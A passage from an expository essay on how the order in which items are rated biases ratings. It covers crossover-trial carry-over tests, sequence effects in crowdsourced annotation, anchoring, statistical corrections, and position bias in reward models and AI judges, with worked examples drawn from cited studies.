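Subtracting this error gives 6 − (−4) = 10, which is the difference between the two first ratings, 60 − 50. Correcting a two-order study with its own estimate of carry-over is therefore the same as discarding the second ratings, and it loses as much precision. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* reports simulations of medical crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in one of two orders. The analysis that allowed for carry-over had no more power than a simple comparison of the first treatments.

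The test on the totals also needs a surprisingly large number of people. When a researcher subtracts one of a person's ratings from the other, that person's generosity cancels, but when she adds them, it counts twice. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) gives this variation between people as the reason for the test's low power. With n people, a standard deviation of σ for ratings of one item, and a correlation of r between each person's two ratings, the standard error of the difference in totals is σ√(8(1 + r)/n). If σ is 20 and r is 0.5, as in the earlier table on first ratings, the results are:

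| People | Standard error of the difference in totals | Chance of detecting an 8-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.0 | 19% |
| 400 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | over 99% |

The last column uses a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Even at that threshold, finding no significant carry-over in a study of 40 people is almost no evidence that there was none.

A significant result can mislead too. Suppose the people who start with A give every item 4 points more than the others would. Their total is then 8 points higher even without any carry-over. If the researcher assigned the orders at random, only chance can make one group more generous, and the standard error allows for that. But if she gave one order to the morning volunteers and the other to the afternoon ones, the groups may differ for other reasons, which the standard error doesn't allow for. She can't check whether the groups were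 equally generous, because she has already used all four of the study's averages to estimate uA, uB, LA and LB. As *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* points out, a two-by-two trial can't identify carry-over without some further assumption.

### The trouble with testing first

Using this test to choose which ratings to analyze can produce confidence intervals that contain the true difference far less often than they should. Peter Freeman showed this in 1989 for a two-stage procedure that medical statisticians had followed for years. In that procedure, the researcher uses all the ratings if the test finds no significant carry-over and only the first ones if it does.

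The gap between first ratings equals the measured gap minus the estimated carry-over error. If there is no real carry-over, the test comes out significant only when one group happens to rate more generously than the other. This chance difference also distorts the first ratings, so the researcher switches to them when they are least trustworthy.

Suppose A and B are equally good, there is no carry-over, and r is 0.5. The researcher tests for carry-over at the 10% level and then for a difference between the items at the 5% level. In the 90% of studies where the first test finds no carry-over, she wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. In the 10% where it wrongly finds carry-over, she wrongly finds a difference about 37% of the time. Her overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 37%, or about 8%.

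The procedure does no better when carry-over is real. With 40 people and totals that truly differ by 8 points, the carry-over test fails to detect it 81% of the time, and the researcher then reports the biased gap.

In *Viewpoint*, Senn found the procedure still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper and used a simulation to show again why it is unacceptable. In 1996, he had proposed a correction, which *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* describes. The researcher multiplies the two thresholds, here 0.10 × 0.05, and tests the first ratings at 0.005. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the gap between first ratings must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, instead of 2, to count as significant. *Projection-based significance test for longitudinally collected functional data under a crossover design* (2022) offers another two-stage test, for studies that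 take many measurements from each person. Its false-positive rate stays the same whatever threshold the researcher sets for carry-over.

For ratings, it is simpler to choose the analysis before looking at the data, based on the number of people and how much carry-over seems plausible. The difference in totals is still worth reporting with its confidence interval, which shows how large an error the study could have missed.

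### Regressing each rating on the one before

When each person rates dozens of items, the researcher can use every consecutive pair of ratings. She fits the equation

rating = β0 + β1 × the rater's previous answer + β2 × the item's average from other raters + error

If people judge each item on its own merits, the previous answer adds no information and β1 is zero. A positive β1 suggests a pull toward the previous answer, while a negative β1 suggests contrast or an expectation that answers should alternate.

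Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted equations of this kind to several datasets from paid online workers. In the largest, workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well a machine translation kept the meaning of a reference text. At least 15 workers rated each of the 12 batches of 100 items. The researchers used hidden repeats and deliberately damaged translations to sort the workers by reliability.

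| Workers | β1, whole batch | β1, first third of the batch | β1, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Rejected as unreliable | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.225 |

A previous score that was 50 points higher raised a good worker's next score by 1.5 points and a rejected worker's by nearly 10. The effect faded over the batch for everyone except the rejected workers. This fits the idea that careful raters need time to settle on a scale, and it supports giving them practice items.

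In two yes-or-no tasks, the effect went the other way. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events happened first in the second. After the researchers removed people who gave the same answer throughout, β1 was −0.19 in the first task and −0.51 in the second. These coefficients come from logistic regression, so they describe a change in the odds. A worker with a 50% chance of choosing a label when she had not just used it would have a 45% chance right after using it in the first task, and about a 37% chance in the second.

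Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect when workers rated the emotions in news headlines. A small negative coefficient disappeared among workers whose ratings agreed reasonably well with experts' ratings. Each worker gave seven ratings per headline, so six other answers came between one rating of anger and the next, which may have weakened any influence of the first on the second.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) nevertheless cites this work as evidence of order effects in ratings of emotional intensity. Its own evidence is a remark by one annotator, who noticed that a run of very subjective texts made signs of objectivity in the next ones stand out, and so scored those as less subjective. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such shifts might explain part of their disagreement. A regression like the one above would be a better test for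 order effects than one person's impression.

### Generous raters and shared orders

A rater's generosity can look like an order effect, because a generous rater's previous and next ratings both tend to be high. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the items' values, 10 for raters' generosity and 10 for random error, and order influences nobody. The variance of a rating is 400 + 100 + 100 = 600, of which generosity contributes 100. The regression then gives a β1 of 100/600, or 0.17, more than five times the coefficient for the good translation workers.

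Adding the rater's average over all her other items to the equation corrects for this. If generosity is the only thing that links her answers, the previous answer predicts the next no better than her other answers do, and β1 returns to zero. Mathur and colleagues added this average in the yes-or-no tasks. For translation, they put each worker's scores on a common scale before comparing them.

Careless raters can hide an effect as well as create one. In the task about the order of events, β1 was +0.20 with all raters included and became −0.51 only after the researchers excluded those who gave every item the same answer.

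Another problem is that the workers in each batch all saw the items in the same order. If an excellent translation leads everyone to rate the next one 5 points too high, the average from other raters is also 5 points too high, and β1 captures none of that shared error. It reflects only the cases where one worker's previous rating differed from the others'. The coefficient of 0.03 therefore probably understates the order effect.

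Mathur and colleagues used another method to find the part of the bias that workers share. Because the batches were in random order, translations that followed a good one should have scored no higher, on average, than those that followed a bad one. They scored 0.18 standard deviations higher with one worker's scores, and still 0.12 higher with the average of 15 workers. Mathur and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by always placing a rival system's output right after a bad translation. Averages for whole systems should be safe if the order is random and there are enough sentences, but the scores of individual translations remain biased, and a developer would use those scores to train an automatic scorer.

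If each rater sees the items in a different order, the researcher can also add the previous item's average rating to the equation, much as Matthews and Stewart did with the real prices of shoes. This separates a pull toward the last number the rater gave from contrast with the last item. It doesn't work if all raters share one order, because each item's own average then already includes the usual pull from the item before it. Adjusting for that pull gives the previous item a negative coefficient, which looks like contrast even if there is none.

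### Rearranging the questions

Raters often answer several questions about each item, and the order of those questions can matter as much as the order of the items. A researcher can test this by randomly assigning raters to forms that ask the questions in different orders.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes results that Beck and colleagues published in 2022 on labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With one of the question orders they tested, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. A classifier trained on the second set of labels would learn from noticeably fewer examples of offensive language. Beck and colleagues again reported order effects in this kind of labelling in 2024.

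In questionnaire experiments, Gehlbach and Barge found that people gave closer answers to similar items when the items were adjacent. In their third experiment, 214 high-school students answered questions about a class. The average gap between paired answers was 0.76 points on a five-point scale when the items were adjacent, and 0.96 when other questions separated them. When adjacent items appeared one at a time, so that students could no longer see their previous answer, the gap was 0.81, which was not significantly different from the gap when the items appeared together.

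Researchers usually judge a set of questions by its internal consistency, measured by a coefficient called alpha that approaches 1 when each person answers all the questions alike. By that standard, the questions about anxiety looked far better when they were adjacent, with an alpha of 0.75, than when they were mixed with others, with an alpha of 0.48.

But a measure with less random error should also correlate more strongly with related measures, and the opposite happened. Correlations between these scales and others, such as effort and sense of belonging, were stronger with the mixed version in 20 of 24 cases. In one case, the correlation between enjoying the class and trying to see things from the teacher's point of view was 0.50 with the mixed version and 0.14 with the adjacent one. In the second experiment, correlations were also stronger with the mixed version in 20 of 27 cases, but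 the first experiment found no difference.

Students also finished the adjacent questions faster, in 130 seconds on average compared with 152. This fits with them taking a shortcut, though they might also have been faster because they didn't have to keep changing the subject. The correlations are the stronger evidence, since they suggest some of the extra consistency came from the layout and not from the students' opinions.

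### Asking for the same rating twice

Having a rater score the same item twice measures her consistency, but her two ratings could differ because of random error, a change of mind or an effect of order. To isolate the effect of order, the researcher has to control which item comes just before. Each rater can score the item once after a strong item and once after a weak one, with half the raters starting with the strong item and half with the weak one. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 14. With 100 raters, the average difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so an effect of 4 points would be clear.

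Repeats within a session keep the rater's mood and general standards fairly constant, but she may remember her first answer and give it again. Repeats in a later session make this less likely but give her more time to change her mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to find someone answering at random but gives only a rough estimate for anyone else. With 20 repeats, a person who agrees with herself 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a project with 10,000 judgements.

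### A trial that found no anchoring

People also rate the same thing twice when they revise a score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers stay too close to their first score when they learn that a paper is better than they thought. They randomly divided 108 computer science researchers into two equal groups and asked everyone to review the same invented paper. One group saw an animated figure with strong results. The other initially saw only its first frame, which showed much weaker results. The experimenter then pretended to discover a technical fault, asked this second group to reload the page, and let them revise their reviews. Blaming a fault gave reviewers no reason to penalise the paper's authors for the mistake.

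| | Frozen figure, first score | Frozen figure, revised score | Working figure from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, from 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation, from 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Anchoring would have left the revised scores below those in the last column. The trial found no significant difference for either score (p = 0.61 for both).

For the overall score, this is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues expected to be able to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they had planned for. With the variances they found, 2.53 and 2.00, and 54 people per group, the standard error of the difference is √((2.53 + 2.00)/54), or 0.29. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.72 points. The frozen figure had lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points, so even if nobody had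 revised anything, the difference would have been significant only about half the time.

The evaluation score is more informative because the frozen figure affected it more clearly and the revisions closed the gap completely. Strong anchoring is therefore unlikely when reviewers get unambiguous new evidence on a specific point. Each group included 13 people who had little confidence in their reviews. Among these people, the revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for those who saw the working figure from the start. This fits the general finding that people rely more on an anchor when they are unsure, but the groups are far too small to confirm it.

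### How much inconsistency comes from order

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various requests are, from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similarly worded items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports that 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in the main results, but 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

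Some pairs in PRISM were identical, which makes them a better test. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person probably had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. These judgments are interpretations of the content, and because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings, it can't show how common missing or improvised preferences are.

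PluriHarms compared people's ratings of different wordings of the same request. In three pairs that the paper treated as equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses. More than a fifth of people rated the two versions over 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences went in both directions. If everyone had seen the versions in the same order, and that order had raised everyone's rating of one version, the averages would have been further apart. The pattern fits random error, personal reactions to wording, or orders that differed between people.

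In the paper's main result, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of the same size. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

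That figure warrants caution because the verdicts came from repeated samples of only five annotators, with 50 as the dividing line, and because it may combine two counts. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when the samples came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 changes would be 11.3%, and the two counts together would be 18.7%. The consistency measure also penalises annotators who carefully separate mild requests from severe ones within a theme. The changed verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the annotators who were kept are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

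None of this inconsistency can be confidently attributed to order. The paper defines order consistency as whether someone makes the same choice when two replies swap places, and it defines a test for this, but its experiments concern time and wording. It also lists varying the order of items among its most expensive checks, suitable mainly for research, although this can be done very cheaply.

The translation ratings allow a rough estimate of how much the previous answer could matter. Even among the rejected workers, a one-point change in the previous answer moved the next one by only 0.19 points. At that rate, the previous answer would have to differ by nearly 80 points between the two occasions to cause a 15-point inconsistency by itself. At the good workers' rate of 0.03, it would have to differ by 500 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The tasks are different, and a change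 in criteria could have a larger effect than the previous answer. Still, an ordinary pull from one answer to the next could account for only a small part of a swing from 10 to 100.

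## Correcting ratings for the order in which they were given

Once a researcher knows that order changed her ratings, she may be able to work out what people would have answered without it. She needs a formula for the influence of earlier answers. The simplest one makes each rating a weighted average of the item's value and the rater's previous rating:

rating = (1 − w) × value + w × previous rating

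The weight w (unrelated to the one in range–frequency theory) is 0 if the previous rating has no influence. If it were 1, the rater would repeat her first answer for every item.

Suppose w is 0.3 and a rater judges three items worth 80, 40 and 45, in that order. Nothing comes before the first item, so she gives it 80. She gives the second 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52, and the third 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 52 = 47.1. The third item is better than the second but gets a lower rating, because the 80 just before the second item raised its rating.

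Solving the formula for the value undoes this:

value = (rating − w × previous rating) / (1 − w)

The second item comes out at (52 − 24)/0.7 = 40 and the third at (47.1 − 15.6)/0.7 = 45, which are the true values. But the researcher has to know w, and correcting with a wrong guess can make the ratings less accurate than they were before.

| Assumed w | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
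| 0 (no correction) | 80 | 52 | 47.1 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.5 (too high) | 80 | 24 | 42.2 |

With w = 0.5, the order is right, but the second item has gone from 12 points too high to 16 points too low. The 5-point gap between the two weaker items has grown to 18.2 points.

Even with the right w, dividing by 1 − w enlarges the random error in each rating, by 43% when w is 0.3 and by 100% when it is 0.5. Corrected averages over many raters are therefore much more dependable than corrected individual ratings.

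### Estimating the pull

If everyone saw the items in the same order, the ratings can't show which row of the table is right. All three rows reproduce the average ratings of 80, 52 and 47.1 exactly, each with a different w and different item values, and more raters would only make those averages more precise. Differences between raters don't settle it either, because people who rated the first item unusually high may also rate the second highly because of the pull, or because people who like one tend to like the other.

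Collecting ratings in a second order makes it possible to estimate w, the weight on the previous rating. If other raters see the item worth 40 just after giving something a 20, they rate it 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34, instead of the 52 it gets after an 80. Both groups rate the same item, so its value cancels when we subtract one rating from the other. The item's ratings differ by 18 points and the previous ratings by 60, so w = 18/60 = 0.3. The same calculation works if one person rates the item twice, once after a strong item and once after a weak one.

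The researcher can also use a measure of value from outside the ratings. In *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, Choplin and Tawney (2010) wanted to know what people would have estimated without an anchor. They couldn't ask for a number first, because that number would have influenced the next one. So they showed 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains a drawing of the Empire State Building and the taller Petronas Towers, and asked them to mark the height of the Sears Tower between the two. Half the passengers then estimated the height in feet, and the researchers used their answers to work out how to convert a mark into feet. The other half said whether the tower was taller or shorter than an anchor of 1,367 feet before estimating its height. The researchers used this group's marks to predict what they would have estimated without the anchor, and found that giving the anchor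 a weight of 0.47 best fit their actual estimates.

Items with known values serve the same purpose. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, had people estimate lengths, so the researchers could compare each answer with the true length. They used a conditional random field, a statistical model that estimates all the hidden values in a sequence together. This can help because a later rating sometimes contains information about an earlier item. For example, if people contrast each item with the one before, an unexpectedly low rating suggests that the previous item seemed good. The corrections reduced the error in people's judgements by more than 20%.

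There are no known correct answers for how much people like things, so a method that learns from known lengths can't be used directly on preferences. In a 2011 follow-up, Mozer and two colleagues developed a procedure that doesn't need correct answers. It starts with a guess at how recent answers affect the current one and uses it to estimate people's impressions of the items. It then uses those impressions to improve the guess, and repeats both steps. They tested it on ratings of the gaps between dots, how appealing films seemed from their advertisements, and the morality of actions, and reported better estimates of people's impressions. The evidence is strongest for the dots, because the researchers could measure the gaps.

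### A correction for five-point scales

On a five-point scale, a 5 can mean "just good enough for a 5" or "far better than anything else here". Hitczenko (2013), in *Modeling Anchoring Effects in Sequential Likert Scale Questions*, allows for this by assuming that each person has a hidden score for each item, which can be any number. A score below −3 produces a rating of 1, and the boundaries between the other ratings are at −1, 1 and 3. Hidden scores for different items can be correlated, since someone who finds credit cards convenient may well find debit cards convenient too.

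The pull acts on the hidden scores. The first item's score is unaffected, and each later one is a weighted average of the person's own opinion and the previous score, which may itself have been pulled. A computer program then searches for the weight, the average opinions and the correlations that make the actual ratings most likely under all the orders people saw. (Hitczenko's w is the weight on the person's own opinion. The figures below give the weight on the previous score, to match the formula above.)

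Hitczenko applied the model to a 2012 survey by the Boston Federal Reserve, in which about 3,140 people rated eight ways of paying, such as cash and cheques, on six qualities. The survey randomly assigned each person one of six orders. The estimated pull averaged 0.08 and ranged from 0.04 for convenience to 0.12 for cost. For all six qualities, the model fitted significantly better with the pull than without it. The six estimates also differed by more than chance would explain, so a researcher can't safely use the w estimated for one question to correct another, even in the same survey.

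The pull was small, but it affected some conclusions. In the ratings for cost, cheques averaged 3.86 and payments by bank account number 3.92, which looks like a tie. After correction, the averages were 3.65 and 3.94. The cheque average fell because cheques came straight after cash in every order, and cash had a high average of 4.49. Hitczenko estimates that anchoring also changed about 13% of the ratings that people gave cheques for ease of set-up after giving cash a 5.

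The correction for cheques depends heavily on the hidden scores. Applying the simple formula to the average ratings, with the same pull, would have lowered 3.86 only to about 3.77. Hitczenko's model assumes that if someone would have rated cash above 5 had the scale allowed it, their next answer is pulled toward that higher value. This is reasonable if people are influenced by their impression of cash, but not if they are influenced by the number they just chose.

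The survey also offers almost no way to check the corrections for cheques, which were the largest. It varied the order of three groups of payment methods but not the order within each group, so respondents always rated cheques straight after cash. The estimate of the pull comes mostly from the items that started each group, and the model assumes the same pull for the rest.

The method worked well in simulations where its assumptions were true. With a pull of 0.05 or 0.2, every estimate was within 0.02 of the true value, and in ten simulated surveys with no pull, the highest estimate was 0.015. Using twelve orders instead of six made no clear difference. But in the real survey, far more people than the model predicted gave all eight payment methods the same rating. Removing these people hardly changed the estimated pull, but having so many of them suggests that using a single w for everyone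 is too simple.

### When the correction has the wrong sign

All these methods assume that people's ratings move toward their previous answer. If a strong item instead makes the next one look worse, the formula makes the error larger. Suppose an item worth 60 gets a 54 because the rater has just given an 80 to an excellent item. Correcting with w = 0.3 gives (54 − 24)/0.7, or about 43.

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, found a contrast effect of this kind when 50 people judged the sizes of ten circles, one at a time. The last five circles were the same large ones for everyone. People rated them 8.99 out of 10 on average if their first five circles had been small, and 6.78 if their first five had been the same large circles.

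In the researchers' model, people score each item by its rank among those they have seen so far. If the t-th item ranks r-th from the bottom, its score is r/(t + 1), plus random error. The items worth 80, 40 and 45 therefore score 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4 before the error is added. The first item gets a middling score however good it is, because there is nothing to compare it with.

To reverse this, we multiply each score by t + 1 to recover the rank. The second item's 1/3 becomes 1, so it goes below the first. The third item's 2/4 becomes 2, so it goes between the other two, which gives the right order. This works even if everyone saw the items in the same order, despite the earlier argument, because we assume exactly how order affects scores and so have no w to estimate. But the method recovers only the ranking, so we can't tell from it that the 80 is far ahead of the others.

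Wang and Pananjady report that their correction often ranked items better than the raw scores did, both in simulations and in their own experiments. The experiments suited the model, though, because participants judged each circle's size relative to the rest of the set and were paid for accuracy. When people rate how much they like something, their scores may depend less on rank.

Another of their experiments suggests that people's use of the scale shifted, rather than their impressions. Fifty people saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Later, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the two circles ratings that didn't match that memory. In such cases, a correction could recover an opinion that the person still holds.

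So the researcher needs to test the direction of the effect before choosing a formula. If raters saw different orders, a good way to do this is to fit a regression with separate terms for the previous item and the previous answer, as Matthews and Stewart did for shoe prices.

### Centring each rater's answers

A common adjustment is to subtract each rater's average from all her ratings, which makes a generous rater comparable with a strict one. Sometimes the result is also divided by the standard deviation of her ratings, which makes a rater who uses the whole scale comparable with one who stays near the middle. Developers of recommender systems have long used similar adjustments. Bell and Koren's *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* first removes what it calls "global effects" to make ratings more comparable. *User Bias Removal in Review Score Prediction* (Wadbude, Gupta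 and colleagues, 2016) proposes two simple ways to remove each reviewer's bias, so that a single model can predict all reviewers' scores from the text of their Amazon reviews.

These adjustments don't correct for order. The ratings 80, 52 and 47.1 average 59.7, so centring turns them into 20.3, −7.7 and −12.6. The two weaker items are still in the wrong order, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that. The order effect that Mathur and colleagues found in translation scores also remained after they put each worker's scores on a common scale.

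Centring also fails if a rater becomes stricter during the session, because it subtracts the same average from her early and late ratings. Centring each part of the session separately could correct for this, but it would also remove real differences in quality between the parts. If the items in one part are worth 70, 80 and 90 and those in another are worth 30, 40 and 50, both sets become −10, 0 and 10. This risk is reasonable only if each part contains many randomly chosen items.

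### When people differ in how far they move

Using the same w for everyone can give individual raters the wrong score even when the average is right. Suppose half the raters ignore their previous answer and the other half have a w of 0.6, so the average w is 0.3. They all think the second item is worth 40. After rating the first item 80, the unaffected raters give the second a 40 and the others give it a 64. Correcting every rating with a w of 0.3 turns these into about 23 and 57. The average is still 40, but raters who agree completely now appear 34 points apart. If they all think the third item is worth 45, even the average is wrong, at about 50.

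Something similar may explain why a correction failed in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), where the anchors were recommendations that people saw before giving their own ratings. The researchers tried a formula that adjusted ratings they knew to be biased, and found it "very problematic", most likely because the effect varied so much between people and between items. They favoured designing the screen to prevent the bias. In later laboratory experiments, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical recommendations biased people's ratings less than numerical ones, although no design removed the bias completely.

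### Why a second opinion may not be independent

A developer can ask a second person to check a doubtful judgement instead of adjusting it. But if both people see the two answers in the same positions, the second may agree with the first only because the positions biased them both in the same way.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a system that takes this into account. It checks labels, such as "answer A is better", and tracks the probability of every combination of two unknowns: whether the label is correct, and whether the checkers share a bias that favours it. The bias might be toward longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

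Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being correct. Without a shared bias, a checker supports a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If two checkers support the label and we treat them as independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds that the label is correct rise from 1.5 to 24, a probability of 96%.

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance of a shared bias, strong enough that checkers support a wrong label 80% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the same bias would raise support for a correct label to about 98%. When we account for the label being correct or wrong and the bias being present or absent, two supporting opinions raise the probability that the label is correct to only 78%.

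More opinions of the same kind may not help. If 16 out of 20 checkers support the label, the calculation that assumes independence puts the odds at about 25 million to one that the label is correct. But we would expect 80% support both for a correct label when there is no bias and for a wrong label when there is. The joint calculation therefore gives a 60% probability that the label is correct, the same as before anyone checked.

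The developer needs a check that the bias affects differently. JABER can request a new label instead of an opinion on the existing one, or refer the case to a more reliable judge. A new label helps only if its author is either less or more swayed by the bias, relative to her reliability. For a bias toward the first answer, swapping the answers should take little effort and be effective. By the same formula, the biased checkers would support the wrong label less than 2% of the time after the swap.

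In an experiment with 40 factual claims, the researchers gave AI checkers misleading background information. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the original label, "refuted", was correct. The background gave the date as 22 September, which misled both the first checker and the model that produced a new label. JABER then referred the case to a third model, which looked up the evidence without seeing the background and restored the right label.

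JABER got all 40 claims right, while the version that assumed independent opinions got one wrong. A version that tracked correctness and bias separately, ignoring the link between them, also made no errors but needed 58 checks, compared with 36 for JABER. In simulations, JABER's combined cost of checking and mistakes was on average 4.65% lower than that version's. These gains are modest and depend on the costs assigned to checks and mistakes. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels in the factual experiment, JABER's total cost was 19% higher than that of the version with separate probabilities.

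Their analysis of an existing dataset, LLMBar, is stronger evidence against relying on agreement. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, later AI judgements supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% when it was wrong, so agreement gave almost no information about whether the choice was correct. JABER doesn't estimate carry-over from earlier items. Using it requires knowing in advance how strongly each bias affects each kind of check, and it handles only labels with two options.

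### Correcting old ratings or collecting new ones

Sometimes people can't rate the items again. Wang and Pananjady give the example of a figure skating competition, where each skater performs once and the judges see a single order. Drawing that order at random gives every skater the same chance at a good position, but the order still affects the result. The only option is to correct the scores afterward, which requires a model or evidence from other competitions.

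Correction is easy and fairly safe if many raters saw the items in separate random orders and the researcher kept those orders. It is also less necessary, because with random orders a simple pull from earlier items doesn't change the ranking. In this case, correction is most useful for restoring the size of the gaps between items. It can also repair a survey that used only a few orders, where some items followed a strong one more often than others did.

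If everyone saw the items in the same order and the items are still available, the researcher should collect new ratings, but she may not need many. She can first calculate how large w would have to be to change her conclusion. With ratings of 80, 52 and 47.1, the third item overtakes the second only if w is above 0.175. She could then ask 100 new people to rate the second item after one they score around 80, and another 100 to rate it after one they score around 20. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the true w is 0.3, her 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.39. That is entirely above 0.175, so she could conclude that the third item ranks above the second. Reliably detecting a pull of 0.08, like the one in the payment survey, would take about 270 people per group.

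New data is also better when each rating matters individually, as when a developer has only one or two judgements of each chatbot answer. A shared w is least reliable for individual ratings, and the correction adds random error that she can't average away. If she can't afford new judgements, she could give the suspect ones less weight when fitting the reward model.

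## What a reward model learns from distorted judgements

When a developer fits a reward model to uncorrected ratings, the model learns their order effects too, including reversals like the one that put an item worth 40 above one worth 45. Comparisons cancel a shift that affects both items equally, but not a preference for whichever item comes first. To see what that preference does to the reward, we can add a bonus, b, for the first item to the Bradley–Terry formula:

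P(first item preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u1 − u2 + b)))

Suppose the bonus for coming first, b, is 1 and A is better than B by one unit. When A comes first, the difference is 1 + 1 = 2, and people choose A 88% of the time. When B comes first, its bonus cancels A's lead, and they choose A 50% of the time. A developer who randomises the positions and then ignores them sees the average, 69%. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.69/0.31), which is about 0.80, a fifth less than the true gap of 1.

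| Position of A | How often people choose A if it is better by 1 | Estimated gap if the true gap is 1 | Estimated gap if the true gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 88% | 2 | 1 |
| Random | 69% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always second | 50% | 0 | −1 |

In general, an order unrelated to the items mostly shrinks the differences between them, while an order that depends on the items creates false differences and can reverse real ones.

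A developer who recorded the positions and has comparisons in both orders can avoid these errors by estimating the position bonus, b, along with the rewards. Choice rates of 88% with A first and 50% with A second correspond to apparent reward gaps of 2 and 0. The true gap is their average, 1, and the bonus is half their difference, also 1. If A always came first, the developer would have only the apparent gap of 2, which could mean a true gap of 1 with a bonus of 1 or a true gap of 2 with no bonus.

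Asymmetric transfer can create a false difference even when the order is random. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A is so detailed that B looks thin to anyone who has just read A. This gives A a bonus of 1 when it comes first. Reading B first doesn't change how people judge A. People then choose A 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 62%, so the model scores A about 0.47 higher than B.

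A reward model scores new answers, so false differences in the ratings it learned from can also distort those scores. If the developer always shows the newest system's answers first, and that system often uses bullet points, the model may learn to score bullet points higher. An accidental imbalance in a single pair does less harm, because imbalances in other pairs tend to offset it.

### Position effects in real data

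It can be hard to tell whether the order in which items are shown is related to their quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether annotators favoured whatever they read last or stronger AI models had written more of the second responses. If stronger models had written more of them, part of the lead reflects better responses, and correcting for position would wrongly remove that part.

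Showing every pair in both orders rules out the second explanation, but the estimated gap still shrinks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports on 27 runs in which AI models chose between two texts, with each pair shown in both orders. The models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in a typical run position alone decided 40% of the items. When position decides, each text wins once, so it scores 50% whatever its quality. If a text wins 80% of the remaining comparisons, its overall score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, and the estimated gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

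People seem to be much less sensitive to position than these models, at least when they can see all the options at once. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots side by side, in random positions, and rank them. The chatbot on the far right was ranked top 28.6% of the time, and the other three between 23.2% and 24.1%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant. When it ranked transcripts of the real conversations, it put the first chatbot top 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. When it held its own conversations, it put the first top 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%.

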